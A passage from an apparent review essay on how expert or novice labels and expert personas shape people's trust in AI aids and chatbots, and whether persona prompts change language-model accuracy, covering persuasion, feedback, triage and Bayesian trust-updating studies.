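Later experimenters could keep the wording constant by showing everyone the same written answer. In *Persuasiveness of arguments with AI-source labels*, Teigen, Madsen and colleagues (2024) had OpenAI's language model GPT-4 write short arguments about health, finance and politics. The specific topics were invented so that nobody would already have an opinion about them. One argument recommended Celunova, a fictional drug for stomach problems.

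The 199 British participants read dialogues in which one character showed such an argument to another, and estimated from 0 to 100 how likely the second character was to act on it. Some read that the argument was "AI-generated", and others that it came from "an AI that has been explicitly trained on medical data", or the equivalent for finance or politics. The human labels were "an average UK citizen" and a professional (a medical doctor, financial analyst or political analyst).

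| Subject | AI, no expertise claimed | AI trained on the subject's data | Average citizen | Human professional |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Health | 55.8 | 57.3 | 71.2 | 76.8 |
| Finance | 49.8 | 55.0 | 62.7 | 69.3 |
| Politics | 54.6 | 61.7 | 66.5 | 73.2 |

Claiming specialist training for the AI made no significant difference in any subject. People in a pilot study had rated the expert sources as more reliable than the others, so the labels conveyed expertise, but they did not clearly make the arguments more persuasive.

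But this test could easily have missed a real effect. If the labels were evenly assigned, about 50 people read each one, and ratings had a standard deviation of around 25 points. By the approximation used for the luggage-screening groups, the test had an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of about 14 points. All three observed differences favoured the specialist AI, by 1.5, 5.2 and 7.2 points. The human professionals' leads over the average citizen were similar (5.6, 6.6 and 6.7 points) and also not significant. Because the experiment did not show even a doctor to be more persuasive than the average citizen about a stomach drug, it is a weak test of whether medical training makes an AI more persuasive.

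In *Trusting Generative AI for Health Advice*, Landrum, Verma and Kehrberg (2026) had 1,502 American adults read conversations in which a patient asked for advice about eggs and cholesterol, chest discomfort, and freezing eggs to preserve fertility. One group read advice from an "AI nurse", which the article describes as "a custom-trained generative AI designed to simulate a health care professional" using medical data. A second group read the same advice from ChatGPT, a general-purpose chatbot "not purpose-built for clinical use", and a third read it from a licensed human nurse.

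In the cholesterol and chest-pain cases, advice from the AI nurse scored 3.13 out of 5 for credibility, compared with 3.21 for ChatGPT and 3.53 for the human nurse. Participants also rated whether the patient should take the advice, on a four-point scale. The two AI systems again scored almost the same (3.20 and 3.22), although Landrum and colleagues had expected the specialist label to help.

Their null result is more informative than Teigen and colleagues'. Based on the standard errors, the AI nurse's credibility advantage is between about −0.22 and +0.06 points, so a useful benefit is very unlikely. Inattention cannot explain the null result, because the survey excluded anyone who failed to identify the source correctly.

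All the advice was accurate and participants got no feedback, so the study cannot show how people treat a specialist model's errors. However, half of the participants read advice that was correct but counterintuitive, such as managing acid reflux instead of rushing to hospital with chest discomfort, which a layperson could take for a mistake. Such advice lowered credibility by about a third of a point on average, and by about half a point in the chest-pain case. If people judged an expert machine's apparent mistakes more harshly, this drop should have been larger for the AI nurse than for ChatGPT. The drop did not differ significantly between the sources, although Landrum and colleagues do not report the specific comparison between the AI nurse and ChatGPT.

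Participants who doubted doctors and preferred to manage their own health tended to rate the AI nurse as more competent, though the correlation was small (r = 0.18). Their ratings of ChatGPT's competence showed no such pattern. Landrum and colleagues suggest that these participants saw the AI nurse as a source of medical knowledge outside the medical establishment. The analysis was exploratory, but it raises the possibility that the specialist label has opposite effects in different groups, which average out to near zero.

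### Why a specialist label may add so little

The chatbot labels had much less effect than Spain's labels for a target detector, most likely because the baselines differed. Spain presented his novice aid as a poor performer. ChatGPT is famous and many participants had used it, and Landrum and colleagues point out that people may already consider it competent in medicine. A fair equivalent of Spain's experiment would need a model that participants believed to be poor.

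Training data may also be a weak credential. Someone who knows that ChatGPT learned from a large part of the internet may assume that its training data included the medical literature. Greussing, Hendriks and colleagues tested the opposite kind of label, a disclaimer about the uncertain data behind a chatbot that answered questions on nanoparticles in sunscreen. Among 508 participants, the disclaimer had no significant effect on how trustworthy they found the chatbot or how credible they found its information. Their prior attitudes mattered more. Hou and Jung's three machine advisers also did not differ significantly in influence. Together, these results suggest that modest changes to a machine's description influence people less than the contrast between a leading firm's system and a failing one.

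The outcome measures may also have hidden part of the effect. Teigen and colleagues asked how a fictional person would respond, and Landrum and colleagues asked what a fictional patient should do. In both studies, participants had no decision of their own to make and nothing to lose.

### A weaker model described as a stronger one

Morabito, McDonald and colleagues (2026), in *Rating the Pitch, Not the Product*, had 162 people work with a real language model and measured their opinions before and after. Each participant used one of six models, which were the bottom, middle and top tiers of OpenAI's GPT family and Anthropic's Claude family. A web page introduced the model by name, release year and scores for reasoning, speed and creativity. The page was accurate for a third of the participants. Another third read about a better model than the one they were using ("oversold"), so someone using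 GPT-3.5 might believe it was GPT-5. The rest read about a worse model ("undersold").

Among these studies, this label comes closest to an expert or novice label on a working chatbot, although it names no profession and its scores are direct claims about performance.

Participants used the model to recreate a target image, write a job application message and invent humorous acronyms. The oversold group initially rated the model's intelligence higher than the undersold group did (5.46 versus 4.79 on a seven-point scale). The oversold group's ratings then fell and the undersold group's rose, but the oversold group's remained higher. In the study by Khadpe and colleagues, the ratings had crossed over.

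Morabito and colleagues list the opening questionnaire before the web page, and in that order the page could not have caused the starting gap in the answers. The gap is unlikely to be due to chance (p = .0009), so they probably listed the steps in the wrong order.

A more serious difficulty is that the groups used different models. Because nobody can oversell the best model or undersell the worst, 36 of the 54 oversold participants had a bottom-tier model and none had a top-tier one, while 36 of the 54 undersold participants had a top-tier model. Using a weak model would lower opinions whatever the web page had promised. Morabito and colleagues therefore held the real tier constant when they analysed the change in ratings, and a more inflated description was still associated with a larger fall. The difference that remained at the end is also hard to attribute to the models, since it favoured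 the people who had mostly used weaker ones.

The label may have affected how much people relied on the model. In the acronym task, Morabito and colleagues scored how closely the wording of each submission matched the most similar message from the model, with higher scores meaning a closer match. The oversold group scored 0.32 and the undersold group 0.17 (p = .001), so oversold participants kept more of the model's words even though their model was usually worse. Because the groups had different models, the difference cannot all be credited to the label, but one would expect people to borrow less from a weaker model. The quality of the finished work depended on the model's real tier and did not vary with the description.

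None of these tasks had right or wrong answers, and Morabito and colleagues describe no feedback on the scores. In the image task, though, participants could compare the result with the target. The oversold and undersold groups differed little in that task on whether the model had met their expectations. They differed significantly only in the acronym task, where quality was a matter of taste. A visible standard may therefore weaken a label's effect. But everyone did the image task first and the acronym task last, so the difference between the groups may instead have grown with time.

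Changes in participants' impressions of the model were related to whether it had met expectations and how confident they had become in working with it, but not to the quality of the work as judged by GPT-5. With no outside assessment of the work, participants seem to have judged the model by how the session felt.

### Human experts and confident wording

Many other experiments compare an AI with a human professional. In *Taking Advice from ChatGPT* (Zhang, 2023), 118 students answered 2,828 multiple-choice questions in 25 academic subjects and could revise each answer after seeing advice from a GPT model. Some thought the advice came from an "AI chatbot" and others thought it came from a human "expert". The label did not significantly affect how much weight they gave the advice.

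This comparison cannot show how an expert label affects trust in a machine, because the two names differ both in expertise and in whether they refer to a human. If people trust experts more but also trust machines more on exam questions, the two effects could cancel out. Participants in Teigen and colleagues' and Landrum and colleagues' studies judged the human professionals more favorably than every AI, but they were judging advice to someone else, while Zhang's students were changing their own answers. Aydin and Malle's legal cases showed a similar difference between whether people approved of an adviser and whether its advice influenced them.

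Confident wording is another cue. UC Irvine (2025) describes a study, led by the cognitive scientist Mark Steyvers, which found that people generally overestimate the accuracy of language models' answers, but that explanations conveying uncertainty can help them tell right answers from wrong ones. Like the confidence ratings in the radar task, wording can change from one answer to the next, whereas an expert label stays the same and so doesn't indicate which answers are wrong.

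### Errors that users never discover

A screener sees a picture, then a one-word verdict on it, and in the experiments is then shown the correct answer. A chatbot's answer may contain a dozen claims, most of them correct, along with reasons that make the wrong ones sound plausible, and the user often asked because they did not know the answer.

People are poor at finding such errors on their own. In *People Overtrust AI-Generated Medical Advice despite Low Accuracy*, physicians sorted a language model's medical answers by accuracy, and 300 participants then rated those answers and others written by doctors. On average, participants rated the low-accuracy answers about as highly as the doctors' answers. Zhang's students weighted correct and incorrect advice about equally.

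Explanations do not necessarily help people catch a language model's mistakes. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025), when a model gave people a wrong answer, they still answered the question correctly 21.8% of the time if they saw only the answer and 17.2% if it came with an explanation. Adding sources instead of an explanation raised the figure to 31.8%, and people also spent longer on the task, apparently because the sources gave them something to check.

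*The Decision to Verify* (2026) cites a study in which people who mainly used chatbots were more confident than others even when they were less accurate. Several of them thought the chatbot was more reliable than a web search because its answers "sounded reasonable". In the elaboration likelihood model, a fluent explanation can act as a peripheral cue even though it looks like an argument.

Users who check few of a chatbot's answers learn of few of its errors, which changes the effect of a label. Suppose that a chatbot is right 90% of the time and that the user checks one answer in ten at random. Over 200 answers, the chatbot makes 20 errors and the user learns of about two. A screener who gets feedback after every bag learns of all 20 errors that an equally accurate aid makes over 200 bags.

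The learning model used for the luggage-screening results gives the user's later estimate of accuracy, starting from the same first impressions of 90% for an expert and 60% for a novice.

| What the user counts as evidence | Expert-labelled chatbot | Novice-labelled chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| All 200 answers, with feedback on each | 90% | 87% |
| Only the 20 answers the user checked | 90% | 75% |
| All 200, with unchecked answers counted as correct | 98% | 95% |

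In the middle row, half of the original 30-point gap remains after 200 answers. In the bottom row, the gap nearly disappears, but only because the user comes to trust both chatbots too much. Trust in the expert-labelled chatbot does not fall in any row. Real users may react more strongly to the two known errors than the simulated user does, but they have few chances to do so.

### What happens when users see the right answers

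Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, tested the role of feedback. Participants answered 30 two-choice questions, mostly on physics and probability, and then discussed five of them with a language model. Depending on the group, the model argued for the right answer in all, half or none of the first four conversations. The fifth conversation measured how much the model still influenced participants. Participants saw the correct answer after each conversation in the first experiment, which had 123 students, but not in the second.

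People learned how reliable a model was only when they received feedback. With feedback, a model that had been consistently right persuaded them 67% of the time, and one that had been consistently wrong persuaded them 21% of the time. Without feedback, even after four conversations, the consistently wrong model persuaded them 48% of the time and the consistently right one 38%. Jones and colleagues treat the two as equally persuasive.

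The choice of questions may have made this harder than it would be in daily life. The participant had confidently answered two of the first four questions correctly, and had apparently answered the other two confidently but wrongly. If so, the good model and the bad model each agreed with the participant twice and disagreed twice. People often judge an adviser by whether it agrees with what they already know, but here agreement did not help them tell the models apart. Jones and colleagues mention earlier research in which people sometimes learned about a human adviser's quality without feedback, for instance when the adviser's guesses were much worse than their own. A professional who uses a chatbot in their own field may be able to judge it this way, but a patient asking about symptoms usually cannot.

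Reliance on the models tended to be high from the first conversations and to fall only when participants saw evidence of errors. It did not grow as participants saw a good model perform well. This fits the middle row of the table better than the bottom one, although five conversations are too few to rule out slow growth. The high initial reliance also offers another reason why specialist labels add little. If people already trust an ordinary chatbot highly, a better title can raise that trust only a little.

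Participants also followed language models more than human advisers, by 83% to 65% in the fourth experiment, and a good record helped the models more than it helped the humans. The human advisers were other participants with no claim to expertise, and Hou and Jung found that machines do well in this kind of comparison.

Jones and colleagues did not vary the model's label. According to their review, no earlier study of persuasion by language models had systematically varied the system's stated or observed accuracy. No known experiment labels the same language model an expert for some users and a novice for others, then follows both groups through errors that they know about. It is therefore unknown whether people punish an "AI doctor" more than an ordinary chatbot for the same mistake. Khadpe and colleagues' crossover does not answer this question because their bot made no planned mistakes.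 The shifts in ratings in Morabito and colleagues' study do not answer it either, because nobody told users how good the work was.

Adding labels to Jones and colleagues' task would be simple, but the study would have to be large. Each participant gives one final answer, either persuaded or not, so the standard deviation is about 0.5 when persuasion is near 50%. Detecting a 10-point difference between an expert and a novice label would take about 400 people in each group. Groups of about 40, as in their first experiment, could detect only differences of around 32 points or more. Groups that size were enough to distinguish a model that is always right from one that is always wrong, but no label in the earlier experiments changed behaviour by nearly 32 points. Longer sessions with several measured conversations would need fewer people and show when any loss of trust begins.

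How easily users notice a model's errors may depend on the profession it is presented as having. Faulty code from a model presented as an expert programmer often fails the first time someone runs it, so users learn of the error quickly. A patient who recovers after following bad advice from an "AI doctor" may credit the advice for the recovery.

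## Whether an expert persona makes a language model more accurate

Most of the experiments described so far gave everyone an equally accurate aid, so participants had no good reason to comply more when it was labeled an expert. Outside the laboratory, the label may be true. If a system called a doctor is right more often than one called an assistant, users have good reason to comply with it more. The label misleads them only to the extent that it suggests more accuracy than the system has.

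A company can call a language model a doctor by putting the title on the screen, where only the user reads it, or by writing "You are a doctor" in the system prompt, the instructions the model receives before the user's first message. It can also train the model on medical material or test it on medical work. Users usually cannot tell whether the title reflects months of training or one line of instructions.

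*What Roles Do System Prompts Really Assign?* (Sampedro Mazon, Yoon and Saad, 2026) cites an analysis of 1,309 system prompts, over 90% of which contained instructions about the model's role or identity. Telling a model that it is a cardiologist does not teach it any cardiology, so the instruction can make answers more accurate only by changing how the model uses what it learned in training.

### Expert personas on questions with known answers

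Zheng, Pei and colleagues (2023), in *When "A Helpful Assistant" Is Not Really Helpful*, tested 162 roles, 112 of them occupations, on nine open models. They used 2,410 questions in 26 subjects from MMLU, a standard collection of multiple-choice exam questions. No role made the models significantly more accurate than they were without one, and some roles made them less accurate. The models were more accurate with roles from the same field as the question than with roles from other fields, but only by 0.4 percentage points.

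Accuracy rose considerably when Zheng and colleagues picked the best role for each question after seeing the results. This is weak evidence that roles help, because with enough attempts some answers will be right by chance. Ten independent random guesses at a question with four options will include the right answer 94% of the time, and they had 162 roles to pick from. When they tried to choose the role in advance, most of their methods did little better than choosing at random.

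Personas affect answers more than ordinary rewording does. Luz de Araujo and Roth (2024), in *Helpful assistant or fruitful facilitator?*, found that seven models varied more across 162 personas than across 30 paraphrases of "a helpful assistant". However, it is difficult to make that variation favour correct answers.

Luz de Araujo, Röttger and colleagues (2025), in *Principled Personas*, made the most detailed comparison of matched and mismatched expert personas. They gave nine open models 21,575 questions from 27 tasks, with randomness switched off. Some personas were fixed for a whole task, such as "an expert in biology". Others matched the individual question and were broad (history), focused (ancient history) or niche (Minoan civilisation).

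The persona either helped or made no significant difference on 78% to 100% of tasks, depending on the model and the kind of expert. One model, Gemma-2-27B, did significantly worse with niche experts on 22% of tasks and better on only half as many. Averaged over models and tasks, focused and niche experts brought significant gains, but broad and fixed ones did not. Each step towards greater specialisation added 0.8 percentage points. Moving from an unrelated field to a related one added 0.2 points, as did moving from a related field to the matching one. The total gain of 0.4 points is the same small advantage that Zheng and colleagues found.

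Irrelevant details could reduce accuracy by more than expertise improved it. When Luz de Araujo and colleagues told the models only a name or a favourite colour, accuracy fell by almost 30 points in the worst case. They compared the worst of 12 names or six colours with the baseline, which exaggerates the problem. If the tests were independent and uncorrected, the worst of six harmless colours would appear to significantly reduce accuracy on about 14% of tasks by chance. But the colours had a significant effect on Llama-3.1-70B on 59% of tasks. If a company introduces its model as "Isabelle, an expert nurse", the name could therefore reduce the model's accuracy by more than the profession improves it.

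*Expert Personas Improve LLM Alignment but Damage Accuracy* (Hu, Rostami and Thomason, 2026) reports a clearer loss of accuracy. Overall accuracy on MMLU was 71.6% without a persona, 68.0% with the shortest expert description and 66.3% with the longest. Hu and colleagues suggest that a persona shifts the model toward following instructions, which interferes with recalling facts. Their experiments do not test that explanation directly, although models trained more heavily to obey system prompts lost more accuracy. This difference between models may also explain why Zheng and colleagues, who used one-sentence roles, mostly found no significant effect.

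Hu and colleagues also tested two models trained on the output of R1, a model that reasons at length before answering. Every persona raised these models' scores for reasoning, coding and science. A novelist persona and a mathematician persona both produced the gain, so it cannot come from mathematical expertise. Hu and colleagues attribute the gain to the extra text, which seems to prompt longer reasoning.

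All four studies used open models that newer systems now outperform. When a current model already answers nearly every exam question correctly, an expert persona can raise its accuracy only slightly.

### Low-knowledge personas

A persona does not seem to control how much a model knows, since models told to answer as a child can still outscore real children. Balog and Bakken (2026), in *"Act Like a 5th Grader" is Not Enough*, told six models to take a reading test as a typical Norwegian pupil of 10 or 11, and added that the pupil might not always answer correctly. Over three runs, GPT-5.4 averaged 97.4%, and the other models scored between 95.6% and 98.5%. Real pupils in the fourth to sixth grades averaged 68.7%.

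Balog and Bakken's pilot did not include a version without the persona, but pretending to be a child cannot have lowered GPT-5.4's score by more than 2.6 points, since the maximum is 100%. The models were given the text, so the pilot tested reading rather than recall.

In tests by Luz de Araujo and colleagues, the education level stated in a persona had a small effect on scores. Each step up from "uneducated" to graduate level added about 0.7 points on average, or 3.5 points in total. The largest Llama and Gemma models often scored higher as the stated education level rose, but the Qwen models mostly did not. A novice persona can therefore mislead users too, because a model presented as a beginner may answer almost as well as it can.

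### Answers that sound more expert

Personas change the style of answers more reliably than their accuracy. In *When Does Persona Prompting Actually Help?* (2026), Xiao, Liu and colleagues had GPT-4o mini answer 1,140 open-ended questions with and without expert roles. A second model, Claude Haiku 4.5, scored the answers from 1 to 5 without being shown which instructions had produced them. With the best method of choosing a role, the score for depth of expertise rose from 3.64 to 3.92 and the score for clarity fell from 4.90 to 4.55. Accuracy hardly changed, at 4.05 without a role and 4.01 with one. The answers also became longer, with more caveats and specialist terms.

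Xiao and colleagues note that automated judges tend to give higher scores to longer answers, so the higher depth score may partly reflect the extra length, a surface feature that would also impress a user.

Ji, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *How Persona Conditioning Changes Open-Ended Task Execution*, tested eight newer models on tasks from real conversations in which users had assigned a role. They ran each task with and without the role. The table shows how much the role changed the scores of five of the models, in percentage points of each scale.

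| Model | Expert depth | Correctness | Following exact instructions |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | +7.7 | +4.5 | −20.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | −0.2 | −4.6 | −17.0 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | +10.5 | +1.6 | −29.3 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | +1.0 | +0.5 | −30.1 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | +19.3 | +9.1 | −28.9 |

Personas did better here than in the exam results, with judged correctness rising in seven of the eight models. But a language model judged both depth and correctness, so confident specialist prose may have raised both scores. In all eight models, the change in depth was more favourable than the change in correctness, so a user who judged accuracy by the extra depth would overestimate the improvement.

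The last column is firmer evidence because software checked whether each answer obeyed rules such as a word limit or a required closing phrase. It seems to contradict Hu and colleagues, who report that personas improve formatting, but they relied on a judging model's overall scores, and an answer can look more professional while breaking an exact rule. Ji and colleagues also say that personas led models to add more unsupported specifics, such as citations and statistics, but the effect in their figures is small, with changes between −2.5 and +0.9 points on the scale for avoiding such claims.

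The professional manner may also fade during a conversation. Sampedro Mazon and colleagues assigned occupations to two small models and scored how fully their answers expressed the role over 30 turns. The role weakened over time, and adding a signal for it directly to the models' internal activations did not slow the decline. A title on the screen stays the same, so it may describe the answers less well by the end of a long conversation than at the start. The scores measured whether answers were coherent and in role, not whether they were correct.

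### A model that is good at part of a profession

A professional title is more plausible for a model trained in that profession, but the model's accuracy can still vary greatly within the profession. In *The Persona Paradox*, Abdullahi, Ghosh and colleagues (2026) tested five medically trained models on triage, which means deciding how urgently a patient needs care. The models read 1,466 cases of suspected stroke or mini-stroke from an emergency department and 201 routine cases. For each case, they chose whether the patient should stay at home, seek routine care or seek emergency care.

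Telling the models they were emergency physicians or nurses raised accuracy by up to about 20 percentage points on the emergency cases, but lowered it by about 10 points on the routine ones. An emergency physician's expertise only partly fits routine complaints. A family-doctor persona might have done better on them, but Abdullahi and colleagues did not test one.

The opposite changes may reflect response bias more than medical skill. The medical personas generally made the models more likely to recommend emergency care, which is usually correct for a suspected stroke and usually wrong for a minor complaint. Suppose a model sends 60% of true emergencies and 6% of routine cases to emergency care, and a persona raises these figures to 80% and 17%. The model's accuracy rises 20 points on emergencies and falls 11 points on routine cases, but its sensitivity (d') is 1.8 both times. Abdullahi and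 colleagues do not report d', so it is unclear from their results how much of the change came from response bias.

Whether the persona helps overall then depends on the patients. If a proportion q of them are emergencies, and the persona adds 20 points on emergencies and costs 10 on the rest, the total change in accuracy is

20q − 10(1 − q) = 30q − 10 percentage points.

The persona raises accuracy only if more than a third of patients are emergencies. At a clinic where one patient in 20 is an emergency, it would lower accuracy by 8.5 points. The same persona could therefore make a model more accurate in a stroke unit but less accurate in a family practice.

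Adjectives in a persona are no more dependable than job titles. Abdullahi and colleagues described some of their emergency physician personas as "cautious" and others as "bold". In two models, the cautious version recommended emergency care more often, as one might expect, but in two others the bold version did.

Medical training does not necessarily help readers tell whether a persona has improved the reasoning, either. Three of the study's authors, all clinicians, compared pairs of answers without knowing which came from a medical persona. On questions about patient safety, they preferred the medical persona in 77.5% of the judgements in which they had at least 50% confidence. When they compared the models' reasoning about triage, they had low confidence in 95.9% of their judgements.

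Abdullahi and colleagues did not ask physicians to triage the same cases, so their results show where the models did better and worse, but not whether they met a physician's standard on any type of case. A model that met that standard on emergencies could still fall well short of it on routine complaints, and the label "AI doctor" would cover both types of case.

A label can be true on average and still lead people to use the model badly. Suppose a model is right on 90% of emergencies and 60% of routine cases, while a nurse working alone is right on 70% of each. If the two kinds of case are equally common, the model is right 75% of the time overall, so a label describing it as better than the nurse is correct. A nurse who always follows the model will also be right 75% of the time, but one who follows it only on emergencies will be right 80% of the time. To do this, the nurse needs to know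 the model's accuracy on each kind of case, which a single label cannot convey.

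## Why errors can cost an expert-labelled aid more

As people keep using an automated aid that they first read a flattering description of, its advantage over one with an unflattering description may last, gradually disappear or reverse.

| Experiment | Content of the label | Task | Feedback | Early effect | After errors or use |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Madhavan and Wiegmann | Expert or novice, perhaps with claims about performance | Luggage screening | Probably after every bag | More compliance with the expert-labelled aid | Crossover at 70% reliability, none reported at 90% |
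| Spain | Origin, standing and test results | Radar target detection | After every image | More trust in the expert-labelled aid | Larger drop in trust, but the expert-labelled aid stayed ahead |
| Mayer and colleagues | Maker's experience and a forecast of errors | Warehouse loading | Points for each truck | More dependence after the flattering description | Difference no longer significant after the first block |
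| *Who's the real expert here?* | High or low pedigree for a human and a machine | Convoy routes | Not reported | Human preferred unless the machine far outranked them | Not tested |
| Khadpe and colleagues | "Professional", "toddler" and similar | Travel booking by chat | None | "Professional" expected to be more usable | Crossover, without planned errors |
| Morabito and colleagues | Name and scores of a better or worse language model | Creative and writing tasks | None on quality | Oversold model rated more intelligent | Gap narrowed, oversold model stayed ahead |

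Only the luggage, radar and warehouse experiments exposed people to repeated errors they could recognise. If the luggage crossover was not due to chance, it has at least four possible explanations, and which aids are at risk depends on the explanation.

### Averaging the label with experience

People may simply combine what they read with what they see. The learning model used earlier for luggage screening treats a first impression as k earlier trials with accuracy r. If the aid is then right in a proportion p of n real trials, the estimate can be written as

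p + (r − p) × k / (k + n)

The fraction k / (k + n) shrinks as n grows but never becomes negative. So if the expert label starts the estimate above p and the novice label starts it below, the two estimates approach p from opposite sides and cannot cross.

Averaging explains much better why the gap sometimes fades and sometimes lasts. The more trials people see relative to the weight they give the description, the more the gap fades. In the radar task, the gap in trust between the labels shrank by about 60%. The formula gives roughly that result if people gave the description the weight of 90 trials. With the same weight, the gap in compliance between the flattering and unflattering warehouse descriptions should have shrunk by about 40% between the first and third blocks, and among younger adults it shrank by a third. The match is loose, since trust and compliance are not estimates of accuracy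 and the warehouse groups were small.

Errors may also count for more than successes. Reichenbach, Onnasch and Manzey found that when people supervised a system with an aid that identified faults, the aid's failures affected their trust more than its correct recommendations did. This extra weight does not produce a crossover either, provided that it is the same for both labels. Suppose that each error counts three times, k is 20, and people expect 90% accuracy from the expert-labelled aid and 60% from the novice-labelled one. After 200 trials with an aid that is right 70% of the time, their estimates are 46% and 45%. Both are far below the true accuracy, but the estimate for the expert-labelled aid is still slightly higher.

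Averaging can produce a crossover if both expectations are above the true accuracy and people hold the higher one less firmly. An expectation of 90% with the weight of five trials falls to 74% after 14 correct diagnoses in 20, while an expectation of 80% with the weight of 100 trials falls only to 78%. These starting expectations are plausible, because many people expect a lot even from a novice machine. The weights are less plausible, because people have more reason to feel sure about a system the military already uses than about one still waiting for a field test.

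### Comparing performance with the promise

People may instead judge an aid by how far it falls short of its description. *Mortal Versus Machine* (Prahl, 2018), a dissertation on human and automated advice, bases a similar idea on expectancy violations theory, first developed to explain reactions to nonverbal behaviour. In this theory, behaviour that breaks an expectation affects people's judgements more than behaviour that confirms it, and can make those judgements more or less favourable. An error by a machine that people expected to be perfect is therefore a worse violation than the same error by a fallible human.

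Surprise alone, however, does not produce a crossover. Suppose that after each trial people move their estimate of an aid's accuracy 5% of the way towards the outcome, which is 100 for a correct diagnosis and 0 for an error. One error then lowers an expert-labelled aid rated at 95 by almost 5 points and a novice-labelled aid rated at 65 by just over 3. If both aids have the same outcomes, the gap between them shrinks by only 5% on each trial and never reverses, because errors surprise people less once they expect less of an aid.

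For a crossover, people have to keep comparing the aid with the accuracy its label first led them to expect, even after they stop expecting it. Suppose they rate an aid by its observed accuracy, minus half of any shortfall from that first expectation or plus half of any surplus. If the expert label leads them to expect 95% accuracy and the novice label 65%, they will rate an aid that is right 70% of the time at 57.5 with the expert label and 72.5 with the novice label. Khadpe and colleagues used this kind of contrast to explain why people rated their "toddler" bot highly.

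This rule puts the expert-labelled aid 15 points behind at every level of accuracy, because the promises always differ by 30 points. But Spain reports that people considered the 90% reliable luggage aid more reliable when it had the expert label. Contrast may affect how satisfied people are with an aid more than how accurate they think it is.

Prahl tested contrast by varying the first of two advisers. His 308 participants made 20 forecasts about running a hospital's operating rooms, such as what share of the gloves ordered should be small. A program or a doctor advised them on the first ten forecasts, and a new program or doctor advised them on the rest. The descriptions presented every adviser as an expert. Prahl measured use of advice with the same ratio as Hou and Jung's influence score. The new adviser gave good advice five times and then bad advice, and participants saw the result.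 On the next forecast, their use of advice fell by these amounts from its average over the previous six.

| New adviser | Replaced a human | Replaced a machine |
|---|---|---|
| Machine | 0.274 | 0.114 |
| Human | 0.203 | 0.076 |

Prahl suggests that an error counts more against a machine when people have just worked with a human, because the switch makes them more aware that they expect machines to be perfect. A human who comes after a machine benefits for the opposite reason. Both comparisons were statistically significant (p = .007 for machines and .049 for humans).

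In the table, though, the simpler pattern is that participants reacted more strongly to bad advice from either kind of new adviser if their first adviser had been human. Those who started with a machine had already received bad advice from it, so they may have been less surprised by bad advice from either kind of adviser later. Prahl acknowledges that the first machine's failures may have ended the expectation of perfection. Since no adviser was labelled a novice, the experiment also leaves open whether people react more strongly to the same machine's errors when its description is more boastful.

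### Refuting the expert claim

An error can also be evidence that the label was false. Someone who reads that an aid is an expert may think that either the claim is true and the aid is excellent, or the claim is advertising and the aid is poor. Enough errors will make the second seem more likely, and the person will then underestimate the aid's accuracy.

The numbers in this example are invented. One user thinks there is a 90% chance that an expert-labelled aid is 95% accurate, as claimed, and a 10% chance that it is only 50% accurate. Another user believes that a novice-labelled aid is about 65% accurate, and holds this belief as strongly as if they had already seen 13 correct diagnoses and 7 errors, which statisticians write as Beta(13, 7). Both aids are then right in 7 of every 10 trials.

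| Trials seen | Expected accuracy, expert-labelled aid | Expected accuracy, novice-labelled aid |
|---|---|---|
| None | .905 | .65 |
| 10, of which 7 correct | .70 | .67 |
| 20, of which 14 correct | .53 | .675 |

The expert-labelled aid starts far ahead of the novice-labelled one but ends far behind it. The first user's odds that the claim is true start at 9 to 1. A correct diagnosis is 1.9 times as likely from a 95% accurate aid as from a 50% accurate one (.95/.50), so it multiplies the odds by 1.9. An error is ten times as likely from the 50% accurate aid (.50/.05), so it divides the odds by 10. After 7 correct diagnoses and 3 errors, the probability that the claim is true has fallen to 45%, and after 14 and 6 it is 7%. Both users have updated their beliefs correctly by the rules of probability, so a crossover need not mean that people resent experts.

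This explanation also fits the difference between the two reliability levels in the luggage experiment. In the example, it takes about 3.6 correct diagnoses to make up for one error, so in the long run the claim remains credible only if the aid is right more than 78% of the time. A 70% reliable aid therefore refutes the claim, while a 90% reliable one confirms it. After 18 correct diagnoses in 20, expected accuracy would be .95 for the expert-labelled aid and .775 for the novice-labelled one. Spain reports the same pattern in people's estimates of reliability.

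A more modest claim of accuracy is safer because a single error contradicts it less strongly. If the expert label had suggested 80% accuracy instead of 95%, the aid's record would support the claim as long as the aid was right more than about 66% of the time, so a 70% reliable aid would be good enough.

The example's weakness is that its user considers only two levels of accuracy. After seeing the aid succeed in 140 of 200 trials, this user would still think it was right half the time. A more open-minded user might split the 10% equally between accuracies of 50% and 70%. Their estimate would be about .67 after 20 trials, the same as for the novice-labelled aid, and .69 after 40 trials, against .68 for the novice-labelled aid. A lasting crossover therefore requires people to think that an aid is worthless if it is not excellent.

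Some people may think like that, which resembles the all-or-none thinking in the perfect automation schema. Treating a mediocre aid as worthless may do little harm. *Decision-making efficiency with aided information* (2025), a paper on automation reliability and task difficulty, cites earlier research in which aids less than about 70–75% reliable could leave people worse off than having no aid. The less reliable luggage aid was on the edge of that range.

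The Association for Psychological Science's *Truth and Lies, Courts and Spies* describes a human parallel in research by Tenney and colleagues. People usually prefer a source who is confident about everything to one whose confidence varies. The preference reverses when both sources make an error and the second had been unsure about the point they got wrong. People then see the second source, whose error does not contradict anything they claimed, as a better judge of their own knowledge. Spain's untested suggestion that confidence ratings protected the expert-labelled radar aid rests on the same idea.

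A label may also affect whether people think an error will recur. In *How Terminology Affects Users’ Responses to System Failures*, Candrian and Scherer (2023) described a system either as self-learning "AI" or as an "algorithmic" system that followed fixed rules. Across three studies, users responded more favourably after an error if the system was called AI. Candrian and Scherer attribute this to stability, the belief that the cause of a failure is permanent. People expect a program with fixed rules to repeat its mistake, but think a learning system may improve.

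The label "novice" could have a similar benefit, because novices learn. "Expert" suggests a finished product whose faults are permanent, especially when it describes the rule-based "expert systems" of the 1980s and 1990s. A novice-labelled aid would then be able to overtake an expert-labelled one even if people agreed on how accurate the two had been so far. But Candrian and Scherer varied the type of system, not its expertise, so their studies support this idea only indirectly.

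### Errors that a person would not have made

Missing a knife in plain view is stronger evidence against an aid than missing one under a pile of toys, but the preceding examples treat all errors alike. Madhavan, Wiegmann and Lacson tested this difference in 2006 with two target-detection experiments. In the first, the aid missed targets on either easy or difficult trials. In the second, it erred either only on difficult trials or on both kinds, and its errors were either misses or false alarms.

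In both experiments, participants who had seen easy errors trusted the aid less and disagreed with it more on the difficult trials than those who had seen only difficult errors. They also became more willing to say that a target was present, and they performed worse overall. Misses and false alarms had similar effects.

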